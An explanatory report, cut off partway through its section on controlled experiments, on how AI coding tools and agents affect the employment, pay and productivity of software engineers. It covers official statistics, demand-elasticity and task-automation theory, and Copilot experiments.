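# How the rapid growth of software output affects the value of software engineers' work

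## How software is made, counted and paid for

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain the programs that run on phones, in cars, in banks and almost everywhere else. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, and their median pay was $135,980 a year, more than two and a half times the median for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (2026). Since 2022, engineers have had AI tools that write code. The newest tools can take a written request and return a finished change to a program while the engineer does something else, so code has become plentiful and easy to produce.

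Rapid growth in software output could make software engineers' work worth more or less. Each program now takes fewer hours of an engineer's time, which would cut jobs if demand for programs stayed the same. But companies can also order software that used to cost too much to be worthwhile, and someone has to see those projects through. We need evidence to tell which effect is larger, and much of it is in units unfamiliar to outsiders, such as commits, pull requests and releases.

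### From an idea to a release

Suppose users of a calendar app keep asking for reminders that adjust when they travel. Someone on the team writes up the request as an issue, an entry in a shared list of things to fix or build. The team members discuss in the issue what the feature should do. Once they agree, a developer takes on the issue and opens a branch, a separate copy of the code where they can work without disturbing anyone else. The developer adds or changes lines of code, usually in several files. Every so often, the developer saves a group of related edits with a short description as a commit, which the team can later undo as a unit.

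When the feature seems to work, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version of the program. Colleagues read the code, ask for corrections and eventually merge it. Travellers don't get their reminders until the team later packages the program as a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

Most of these steps leave a record, often on GitHub, a website where developers store projects and work on them together. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) orders these records in six levels: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Downloads, use and sales come after release. "Software output" can mean any of these, and the choice matters because the gains from AI shrink steeply from lines of code to releases.

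Lines of code, commits and releases are all flawed measures of software output. A developer who deletes five hundred redundant lines improves the program but lowers its line count. Some developers commit every ten minutes and others once a day, so their commit counts are hard to compare. A release is closer to what users care about, but it may contain one small fix or a year's work.

Much software never appears in public counts. Only 10 percent of US software developers work for software publishers, the firms that sell programs as products. Another 29 percent work in computer systems design, largely building and running systems for clients, and banks, insurers and manufacturers employ many of the rest. A payroll system that an insurer builds for itself has no price, download figure or app store page, though the engineers who built it earned ordinary salaries.

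### How much of the week goes on code

Developers spend less of their time writing code than most outsiders expect. *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019) reports that studies put the share between 9 and 61 percent. It also presents its own survey of Microsoft developers, which drew 5,971 responses.

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what people count as coding. *Time Warp* (2025), a later Microsoft study, asked developers how many hours they spent on various activities. Meetings and communication took about 12 percent of the week, coding 11 percent, debugging (finding and fixing errors) 9 percent, designing new systems 6 percent, and pull requests and review 5 percent. They wanted to spend about 20 percent on coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports that surveys by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian both found a share of 16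 percent. A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put it above 60 percent by including related work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does).

If a tool made writing code instantaneous and changed nothing else, a developer at the low end of this range, who spends 11 percent of the week writing code, would get through about 12 percent more work in the same hours. A developer at the high end, who spends 61 percent, would get through more than two and a half times as much as before. Neither figure is a forecast, since today's tools also debug, test and help with design, and most of these surveys cover working weeks from before such tools were common.

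In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) take the low estimates as a sign that writing code was never the bottleneck. They argue that engineers' own accounts of their work point to other constraints: deciding what to build, checking and taking responsibility for what is released, and understanding the program, the business and its surroundings well enough to do either.

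### Three generations of tools

The first widely used AI coding tool, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022. It is an autocomplete tool that suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts, edits or ignores them. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Autocomplete speeds up typing but does not change the later steps, and developers have to spend time checking its suggestions. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which Copilot users spent 22 percent of their time evaluating suggestions and 14 percent writing new code. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, developers also began pasting questions and code into chatbots.

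Coding agents spread from early 2025. Robbes and colleagues define one as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The developer describes a task, and the model responds with a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file, changes it or runs the program's tests. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request, sometimes after asking the developer's permission, and feeds the result back to the model, which then generates its next step. If a test fails, the model can use the error message in its next attempt. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, helped bring such agents into ordinary use. At that time, the developer typically watched the agent work, approved its edits and made the commits.

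The third generation works alone. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that developers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote computer, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer gets a notification and reviews the result. On the ladder, Demirer and colleagues treat autocomplete as help with lines of code only, whereas an agent that works alone can produce everything up to and including the pull request.

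The boundary between the second and third generations has since blurred. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on how large a task the developer gives them and how closely the developer supervises. Vibe coding is the unsupervised extreme, in which the user has an agent build software without following its work or reading the code. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with what they call agentic engineering, in which an engineer directs the agent and stays accountable for what it produces.

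Developers adopted coding agents quickly. By February 2026 Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 22 and 29 percent of the 128,018 GitHub projects they examined had used them. They based the estimate on traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and co-author credits, which developers can switch off.

By late 2026 agents can build whole features, fix bugs and submit the result for review, and developers use them for anything from vibe coding to discussing a system's architecture and complex debugging, according to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). In a survey of engineers at one company, reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 30 percent named work in unfamiliar code or technologies as the agent's main value, and 31 percent named speed on their usual tasks. Developers are more cautious where mistakes are serious. Those in *Human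 oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks when working on large companies' live systems.

Researchers disagree about how much of the process people will continue to do. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can already meet every goal of review faster than people can, which would leave humans to check only high-stakes changes such as security-critical code. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain responsible for verification even if the technical obstacles disappear, because law and professional norms can require it. The outcome affects the value of engineers' work because employers must keep paying people for the steps that still need them.

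### Four measures of what the work is worth

Researchers can't observe the value of an engineer's work directly, so they look at employment, hiring, pay and advertised vacancies, which can move in different directions at once.

Suppose a company has 100 engineers, loses ten each year to other jobs or retirement, and normally hires ten replacements. If it hires only five one year, its hiring halves but its employment falls by only 5 percent, without any dismissals. If the five people it did not hire would all have been beginners on low salaries, the median salary of its engineers rises, although none of them got a raise. The same change would look like a mild decline in employment figures, a slump in hiring figures and a boom in pay figures.

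Official projections show a real example of this gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of computer programmers to fall by 7,200 between 2024 and 2034, but still projects about 5,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. For software developers and testers together, it projects 106,100 openings a year over the decade to 2035, fewer than a fifth of them from growth. Because so much hiring is replacement, a firm can shrink or reshape its staff by leaving posts empty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms adjust to AI mainly this way because layoffs bring severance costs and destroy the knowledge of the company's systems that makes AI tools useful. If so, total employment will be among the last figures to change.

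Vacancies can react sooner, since employers can easily withdraw an advertisement, but they measure intentions to hire, and one advertisement may represent several jobs or none. The Bureau's wage survey leaves out the self-employed, so it no longer covers an engineer who quits to build a product alone with a few AI agents.

### Programmers and developers in the official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the people who write software mainly between two occupations. It says software developers work out what users need, design the program and plan how its parts fit together, and that writing code "is not their primary responsibility". Computer programmers turn those designs into code and test it, according to the Bureau's *Computer Programmers* (2025).

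| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Projected change in jobs | −6% (2024–34) | +10% (2025–35) |

Someone looking for the effect of AI can therefore find either a steep fall or strong growth in the same agency's figures. Fortune (2025) reported that the number of programming jobs had dropped to about half its early-2000s peak of more than 700,000, and that the Bureau expected developer jobs to grow by 17 percent in a decade.

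The decline in programmers' employment is weak evidence about AI, because about four fifths of it had happened by 2022. The number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 352,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* series, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from a household survey. Some of the decline may also reflect a change of title. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects more skilled programming tasks to pass to developers, and some programmers become developers as they gain experience.

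The official line between programmers and software developers also fits actual jobs badly. Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, examined a 2018 census sample for *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), in which people described their duties in their own words. People classed as software developers often wrote things like "write code" or "programming", and a classifier trained on the answers ranked developers among the occupations closest to programmers. Yet the Labor Department's database of occupational skills barely mentions coding among developers' tasks. A score inferred from that task list would have put developers below Crane and Soto's cutoff for a coding occupation, so the economists overrode the score.

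That decision matters a lot, since developers held 1.37 percent of US jobs in 2022 and programmers 0.29 percent. Crane and Soto's full group of "coders" also includes computer scientists, web developers, database administrators and a few smaller occupations, and makes up 3.7 percent of employment. Employment in the full group has kept growing since 2022, though more slowly than before. Employment of developers alone reached a record in early 2026, as Bessen (2026) notes in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*.

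Counts of the same occupation can differ widely between sources. For 2024, the Bureau's handbook lists 121,200 computer programmers, while the household survey lists 325,000, even though that figure covers only full-time employees. The handbook relies mainly on employers' reports. In the household survey, officials assign an occupation based on the job title and duties people give, and many people whose employers classify them as developers probably describe their work in terms that sound like programming. Trends are reliable only within one survey, and figures from the two are not comparable.

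## Economic theory: when cheaper software raises or lowers demand for developers

Whether cheaper software raises or lowers demand for developers depends largely on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by one percent. Bessen (2019) used it in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* to work out how rising productivity changes employment within a single industry. Bessen studied cloth, steel and cars, but the reasoning also applies to software.

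### The basic result

Suppose each developer produces A units of finished software a year, so L developers produce A × L. Assume for now that each developer's annual pay, w, is the only cost and that competition holds the price down to cost. The price of one unit is then w/A. The number of developers needed, L, is the quantity buyers order at that price divided by A.

A rise in A pulls employment in two directions. Each unit takes less labour, which cuts jobs, but each unit is also cheaper, which brings in orders. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, orders grow in proportion to A^e. Dividing by A gives the result:

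employment is proportional to A^(e − 1)

Employment rises with productivity when e is above one and falls when e is below one.

If 100 developers produce 100 features a year and AI raises each one's output by 50 percent, the cost of a feature falls by a third. If e is 0.5, buyers order about 122 features and employment falls to about 82 developers. If e is 1, buyers order 150 features and all 100 developers keep their jobs. If e is 1.5, buyers order about 184 features and employment rises to about 122 developers. These elasticities are illustrative, as are the other worked figures in this section.

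In the first case, software output grew by 22 percent while jobs fell by 18 percent. Demand for developers can therefore fall even when software output grows rapidly.

In the formula, A measures only software that someone can use, so a developer who writes three times as many lines but finishes the same number of features has the same A as before. Quantity means distinct programs, features and custom versions. It excludes copies of an existing program, which cost almost nothing to make and take hardly any developer time.

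The assumption about competition matters less because many companies build software for their own use. Their price is their own cost, which a productivity gain lowers directly. But a seller with few rivals can keep part of the saving as profit, and then orders grow by less.

### When developers are only part of the cost

Besides developers' pay, the cost of software includes servers, managers, designers, sales staff, customer support and the AI tools themselves. If developers make up half the cost and AI doesn't change the other half, a 50 percent gain in developer productivity lowers the total cost by a sixth. It would fall by a third if developers were the only cost. Buyers therefore see a much smaller price cut, but each unit of software still needs a third less developer time.

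| Price elasticity of demand | Change in developers if they are the whole cost | Change if they are half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | −27% |
| 1 | none | −20% |
| 1.5 | +22% | −12% |
| 2 | +50% | −4% |
| 3 | +125% | +15% |

For small productivity gains, the break-even elasticity is one divided by developers' share of the cost, so it is 2 when their share is half and 4 when it is a quarter. It rises with larger gains because developers' share of the cost shrinks as their productivity grows. If their share starts at half, a 50 percent gain raises the break-even elasticity to about 2.2.

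The same arithmetic limits how long employment can grow. However productive developers become, the price can't fall below the half of the cost that isn't their labour, so orders eventually stop growing while the labour in each unit keeps falling. With an elasticity of 3, employment rises by about 19 percent when productivity doubles, returns to its starting point when productivity reaches about 4.2 times its old level, and is 40 percent below that point at ten times. AI may lower the other costs too, which would let employment grow for longer. In general, developers benefit less from a gain confined to their own work than from one that makes the whole product cheaper.

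Spending on software can be a misleading guide to demand for developers for the same reason. With an elasticity of 1.5 and developers accounting for half the cost of software, the 50 percent productivity gain raises total spending on software by about 10 percent but reduces the number of developers by 12 percent.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Each unit of power took less coal, but people found so many new uses for the cheaper power that total coal consumption rose. As with developers in the result above, people use more of a resource when it becomes more productive and demand for what it makes is elastic enough.

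Programmers took up the idea early in the AI boom. In *Jevons paradox*, published that July, Willison (2024) suggested that cheaper code might "massively" increase demand for custom software, and also increase demand for engineers, because the expense of hiring one would be easier to justify if each produced more.

The Jevons paradox requires total use of the saved resource to rise, and in the 0.5 example above that use falls. People often apply the name to any case in which something gets cheaper and sells more, but that is ordinary demand.

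*Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) applies the Jevons paradox to tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reports that total spending on language models roughly doubled after late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023. The resource being used more here is machine time. Companies would run up the same bills whether they used agents to expand their developers' work or to avoid hiring developers, so the figures leave the question about jobs open.

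### How the demand for cloth ran out

The elasticity of demand is unlikely to stay constant. American textile mills adopted the power loom in 1814, and for most of the time since then, employment in the industry grew even as machines transformed it. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. But the number of production workers making broadwoven textiles in the United States fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Steel and car making later followed the same path, with decades of job growth and then decline.

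In Bessen's explanation, people value some uses of a good more than others. A first set of clothes, for example, is worth more to its owner than curtains. People buy cloth for every use worth more to them than the price. While cloth is expensive, many uses are worth slightly less than the price, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once cloth is cheap, people already have it for nearly everything they want, and another price cut changes little.

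Software projects work the same way. A company might have 100 possible projects, the first worth $1,000 to it, the second $2,000, and so on up to $100,000. It builds each one worth more than it costs, and a developer costs $100,000 a year.

| Cost of a project | Projects the company builds | Developers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 20 | 16 |
| $50,000 | 50 | 25 |
| $20,000 | 80 | 16 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 9 |

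Employment rises until the cost of a project falls to half the value of the best one, then declines, even though productivity keeps improving and the company keeps adding software. Bessen proves that for several common distributions of value, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it.

Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity of demand fit this pattern in all three industries. Elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. The model tracks employment closely over very long periods, but foreign competition cut textile jobs after 1995 and steel jobs after 1982 by more than the model predicts. People's uses for software also may not be spread out like their uses for cloth.

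This account suggests that the speed of change matters for software. The cotton industry took about a century to raise its productivity thirtyfold. If AI did the same for software in ten years, the industry could boom and decline within one career. Bessen expected the analysis to hold for only ten or twenty years, partly because rapidly falling costs could satisfy demand in markets that were still growing.

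New products can postpone that point. A list of software projects from 1990, for example, would not have included a smartphone app. In a 2026 essay on developers' jobs, Bessen writes that growth could turn into decline if either active demand for new or improved software ends or software production no longer needs human labour.

### Whether unmet demand for software exists

In a note for Apollo, Slok (2026) made the optimistic case for professional workers in general. Slok argued that AI lowers the cost of legal, accounting and consulting work, so clients buy more of it and the number of firms and workers in those fields grows. Slok calls this the "Jevons employment effect" and cites as evidence a fall in unemployment among young workers and a record number of new businesses. The note's chart of the expanding professional market is only an illustration.

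Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, a Fortune article about the note, argues that coal use grew because steam power created new industries. Cheaper legal memos and financial models may not attract many new customers if most people who wanted them were already buying them. Angelo writes that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew. Angelo also notes that Slok credits the fall in youth unemployment to young people founding companies, which is different from professional firms hiring more beginners.

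There is a stronger case for unmet demand in software than in most professional work. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast software with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much. By their account, the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. They think demand is nowhere near its limit and point to the one-off tools people now build for themselves because doing so has become cheap.

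The history shows that demand grew, but not how much of the growth came from falling costs. Over the same decades, computers became much cheaper, incomes rose, and the internet and smartphones gave people new places to use software. All of these would have raised demand even if developers had become no more productive. Bessen (2026) infers that a 50 percent productivity gain should add jobs because software output has grown faster than output per developer for two decades. This inference has the same weakness. Some of the output growth had other causes, so the true elasticity is probably lower than the trend suggests.

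In *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Rutt, who has spent most of a career building software companies, imagines a manufacturer with 50 employees, a business system that everyone hates, a few spreadsheets for running the shop floor and a whiteboard for the production schedule. If development costs fell by a factor of ten, the firm could commission a tool to read data from its own machines, track scrap and prepare compliance documents. Each new program would then need connections to the others, which would create more work, whereas cheaper coal in the factory never created a need for coal in the accounting office.

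Rutt then gives the best argument against this, which is that the manufacturer may lack software because nobody there can specify it, manage the project or deal with it when it breaks. Hospitals keep manual processes because of regulation, staff resistance and the difficulty of connecting systems, and cheap code solves none of these problems. Rutt replies that a company's capacity to handle software depends partly on cost, since a firm that spends less on development can afford a part-time technical employee. But Rutt concedes that this is the weakest part of the argument.

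Development is only part of what a buyer spends on software. Suppose a manufacturer spends as much on choosing, installing and running a new system as on developing it. Cutting the development cost by a third then lowers the full cost by only a sixth. Demand for software may therefore respond weakly to cheaper code even if it is highly elastic with respect to full cost.

### When AI takes over tasks

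So far AI has made developers faster at everything they do, but it can also take over some of their tasks completely. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks performed by people or machines, and separate three forces. Displacement moves tasks from people to machines and cuts demand for labour. Higher productivity lowers costs and raises demand for the tasks people still do. Reinstatement creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. They attribute slower US employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

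Whether displacement reduces developers' work depends partly on how much money AI saves. Suppose a feature takes ten hours of a developer's time at $100 an hour, AI takes over five of those hours, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. If the AI costs $450 per feature, the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $950. Orders rise by 8 percent, but each needs half as much labour, so developers' work falls by 46 percent. If the AI costs $50, the total cost falls to $550, orders grow to almost two and a half times their original number, and developers' work grows by 23 percent. Developers fare worse when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it replaces their labour while attracting few new orders.

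If AI performed every task, cheaper software would create no jobs, however elastic the demand. Complete automation has been rare, though. Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, disappeared largely because of automation. Some others, such as boarding-house keeper and telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. This record is reassuring, but it covers machines that each did one thing. Agents that can turn a written request into a finished code change perform a much larger part of the job.

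New tasks are harder to foresee. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. US statistical agencies did not recognise data scientists before 2018 or forward deployed engineers, who build software inside a customer's organisation, before 2025. But new work often goes to different people, so someone who loses a job writing routine code may not be hired to design systems or supervise agents.

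### Why it matters which tasks AI takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives a reason why pay and employment can move in opposite directions. In its formal model, every job bundles expert and inexpert tasks, and each worker must be able to do all the tasks left to people. If machines take over the easier tasks, only the hard ones remain, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If machines take over the hardest tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls.

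Computers produced both outcomes in two similar-looking office jobs. Software took over the basic bookkeeping of accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their average hourly pay rose by 39 percent after inflation, from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their most skilled work, such as computing prices and tracking stock, and kept the counting and shelving. Their pay fell by 13 percent, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi driving, where satellite navigation automated drivers' knowledge of the streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

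Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations by comparing official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They scored the expertise each task required by its vocabulary, assuming that describing expert work takes rare words specific to one field. Where a job's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by about 18 percent and employment tended to shrink. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment growing in occupations that gained tasks and shrinking in those that lost them.

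Employment of accounting clerks may have fallen partly because each clerk could do more and companies needed only so much accounting, not just because few people qualified. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this as a plausible alternative, but their model excludes it by assuming an elasticity of demand above one. Either could explain the fall in employment, but only a shortage of qualified people gives a clear reason for pay to rise.

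Autor and Thompson apply the theory to software. AI takes over standard code, syntax lookup and routine debugging, which senior engineers find easy. Senior engineers then spend more time on architecture and difficult problems, and their pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert part of the job. Entry-level pay should therefore fall, but employment might increase as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill take up the work.

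The second half of that prediction holds only if employers want such people. A company whose senior engineers can hand routine work directly to an agent may not need beginners at all, in which case junior pay and hiring would both fall. The boundary between expert and inexpert work has also moved. Autor and Thompson had tools like GitHub Copilot in mind, but developers now discuss architecture and complex bugs with agents. Rutt compares human judgment to a scaffolding plank that AI keeps raising from below.

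Both sources raise the concern that if firms stop hiring beginners, nobody will gain the experience that senior work requires. Autor and Thompson expect institutions like apprenticeships and medical residencies to provide this training if experienced workers become valuable enough. That could take years, during which the shortage of experienced workers would raise the pay of people already in the profession.

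### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

Estimates of AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, usually add up the affected tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that this method overstates job losses when a failure in one task spoils the rest. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Similarly, a program that serves the wrong purpose or crashes is nearly worthless, however well the other work was done.

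One economic model of automation multiplies the qualities of the tasks in a job. Suppose a developer divides the week equally among four tasks: deciding what to build, writing the code, testing it and releasing it. If the quality of each is 1, output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the coding at the same quality, the developer has a third more time for each of the other three tasks. If their quality rises in proportion to the time spent, output becomes 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, or about 2.4 times as much. Counting only the quarter of the week saved would give a gain of one third. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* calls the extra gain the "focus effect".

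If AI takes over k of n tasks, output is multiplied by θ^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k), where θ is the quality of AI's work relative to the developer's earlier work on the same tasks. In the four-task example, output would stay level even if AI coded only 42 percent as well as the developer had. The developer becomes more valuable by concentrating on the remaining tasks, and pay can rise.

Much of the effect depends on assuming that a third more time brings a third more quality, but extra hours usually help less and less. If the extra time improved the other three tasks by only 10 percent each, output would rise by 33 percent, no more than the ordinary arithmetic gives. Developers who spent the freed time reading the agent's code would gain even less.

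Higher productivity can raise or lower the number of jobs. Imas describes ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, and customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm keeps one worker, who may be very well paid.

Imas argues that a firm gains little by automating one task out of twenty, because it still has to employ someone for the other nineteen. If only one task remains, automating it saves the whole salary, so the firm may spend heavily to do it. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk, and even a job with many tasks could suddenly lose value after years of gains. By this reasoning, software developers, whose weeks mix meetings, design, debugging and review, look safer than workers in the official occupation of computer programmer, who mainly code and test.

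The second concerns the order of the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and lets AI perform several neighbouring ones as a chain. A firm may then give AI a step that people do better, because it lies between two steps that AI does well. One likely reason is that handing work back and forth takes time, since a person who steps in halfway has to read everything done so far. An agent that writes code, tests it and submits the change already performs such a chain, and a review in the middle would interrupt it. The paper finds that AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. If AI does both the coding before testing and the release preparation after it, being better than AI at testing would protect developers less than Gans and Goldfarb's model implies.

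### More jobs or higher pay

All the calculations so far assume that companies can hire as many developers as they like at current pay. When demand for developers rises, the number of people able and willing to do the work determines how much employment rises and how much pay rises.

In the earlier case, developers are the whole cost, e is 1.5 and productivity rises by 50 percent. If unlimited recruits were available, employment would grow by 22 percent and pay would stay the same. If nobody could enter the profession, employment would stay the same and pay would rise by 14 percent. If each 1 percent rise in pay attracted 1 percent more developers, jobs and pay would both rise by about 8 percent. If it attracted 4 percent more, jobs would rise by 16 percent and pay by 4 percent. Higher pay offsets part of the fall in software prices, so the combined gain in jobs and pay is smaller when recruits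 are scarce.

When demand is inelastic, the same logic implies lower pay. With e at 0.5, pay would fall by a third if nobody could leave the profession. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff that far, so some of the effect would probably be fewer vacancies and longer job searches instead.

*Pathways to Adjustment* compares the markets for computer scientists and electrical engineers during the booms of the 1970s and the 1990s. Rising demand in the 1990s led to more employment growth and smaller pay increases than in the 1970s, largely because the pool of skilled workers abroad had grown and immigration in these fields had increased.

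The labor market's response to rising demand changes over time because training engineers takes years. Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineering degrees are long and rigid and that firms cannot easily find substitutes for engineers. A surge in demand therefore raises pay sharply at first. Higher pay draws more students into engineering, but they graduate several years later into a market that may have cooled. Economists call the resulting swings cobweb cycles.

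Petroleum engineering went through the first part of such a cycle. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, retirements and a jump in oil prices in the early 2000s sharply raised hiring and starting salaries, and US universities quadrupled their number of petroleum engineering graduates between 2003 and 2013. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) found that engineering enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects and that students looked ahead to some extent.

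Expectations about AI could affect developers' pay on their own. If students avoid computer science because they expect agents to do the work, fewer developers will be available several years later, and pay could rise even if demand has barely grown. AI can also add to supply directly by letting people without engineering training do some of the work. A change in developers' pay is hard to interpret without knowing how many people are entering the field.

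### Telling the cases apart

The theories predict different combinations of changes in jobs and pay. The table shows the direction of each change compared with what would have happened without AI.

| Case | Developers' jobs | Developers' pay | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the work and demand is elastic | More | Same or higher | Organisations that had no developers start hiring them |
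| AI speeds up the work and demand is mostly satisfied | Fewer | Same or lower | Software gets cheaper but people use little more of it |
| AI takes over tasks at little saving | Fewer | Same or lower | Software barely gets cheaper while spending on AI rises |
| AI takes over the easier tasks | Fewer | Higher | Employers demand more skill for the same job title |
| AI takes over the expert tasks | More | Lower | People with less training get the jobs |
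| AI takes over some of several interdependent tasks | Depends on demand | Higher | Each developer finishes far more software than the saved hours explain |

Employment can fall either because demand for software is satisfied or because developers lose their easier tasks, so we can't tell which happened from employment data alone. We can tell from pay if we compare people with the same level of experience. Average pay is less reliable because it rises when companies stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. For the same reason, a widening gap between junior and senior pay is better evidence for Autor and Thompson's theory than a rise in average pay.

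Counts of lines, commits or even releases are weak evidence of demand, because output rises in nearly every case. More useful evidence would be how many people use or pay for the additional software, and how much they spend. Even a rise in spending is ambiguous without data on how much goes to developers and how much to AI companies, cloud providers and others.

Rutt suggests watching industries that have never had much custom software, such as construction, agriculture, small manufacturing and local government. If they begin to hire developers as costs fall, there is a large unmet demand for software. If they buy AI tools and have their existing staff build what they need, the demand exists too, but they are meeting it without developers. If they do neither, something other than the price of code was holding them back.

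## Controlled experiments on how fast developers work with AI

The effect of AI on developers' jobs depends partly on how much more work each developer can finish, and randomised experiments are the most direct way to measure that. Researchers randomly assign which developers get an AI tool, or which tasks they may use it for, and compare the results. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because keen or skilled developers may adopt tools first. Most of the experiments measure task-level productivity, meaning output or time on a single piece of work such as a pull request, rather than finished software.

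The three best-known results come from studies of autocomplete and the assistants of early 2025. They are now out of date, but people still quote their figures as if they described current agents.

### A toy web server in half the time

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release. Each had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The researchers gave 45 of them, chosen at random, Copilot and a one-minute introductory video. The other 50 could use anything except Copilot, including web search. The researchers timed each programmer until the program passed twelve automated tests, and pay ranged from $20 for the slowest finishers to $160 for the fastest.

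Developers with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes to finish a programming task, and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 21 to 89 percent. Only 35 people in each group finished, and the averages exclude the rest. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but that pattern could be due to chance.

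The task suited the tool unusually well because it was short and self-contained, tests defined success, and the internet has many similar programs that a language model could have learned from. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

### Copilot at three companies

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs rather than a set task. They analysed experiments in which three companies randomly chose which developers got Copilot earlier, and they counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

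| Company | Developers | Period of the experiment | Estimated change in pull requests for Copilot users | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | Jul – Dec 2023 | +18% | 19 |
| An electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept – Oct 2023 | +54% | 43 |
| All three, after exclusions | 4,867 | | +26% | 10 |

The true effect is probably between about 6 and 46 percent, which is two standard errors either side of the combined estimate. Only Microsoft's result is clearly different from zero by itself. Its developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the experiment, so a 27 percent rise means roughly one more a month.

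The estimates are imprecise largely because many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5 percent of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5 percent. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with an offer completed only 4 percent more pull requests than those without one, a difference that chance could explain. If an offer does nothing for people who ignore it, the whole difference must come from those who used Copilot. Dividing 4 percent by the gap in Copilot use between the two groups over those weeks, about 18 percentage points, gives a gain of about 22 percent per user, but it also magnifies random noise. The 26 percent in the table comes from a refined version of this calculation that gives more weight to weeks when the two groups' use differed most.

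Cui and colleagues found a smaller gain, 6 percent, when they compared adopters with non-adopters without relying on the random assignment. Accenture ran a second experiment but abandoned it after laying off 42 percent of the participants. Rough data from that experiment suggested a fall in pull requests, and including that data would cut the combined estimate to 21 percent.

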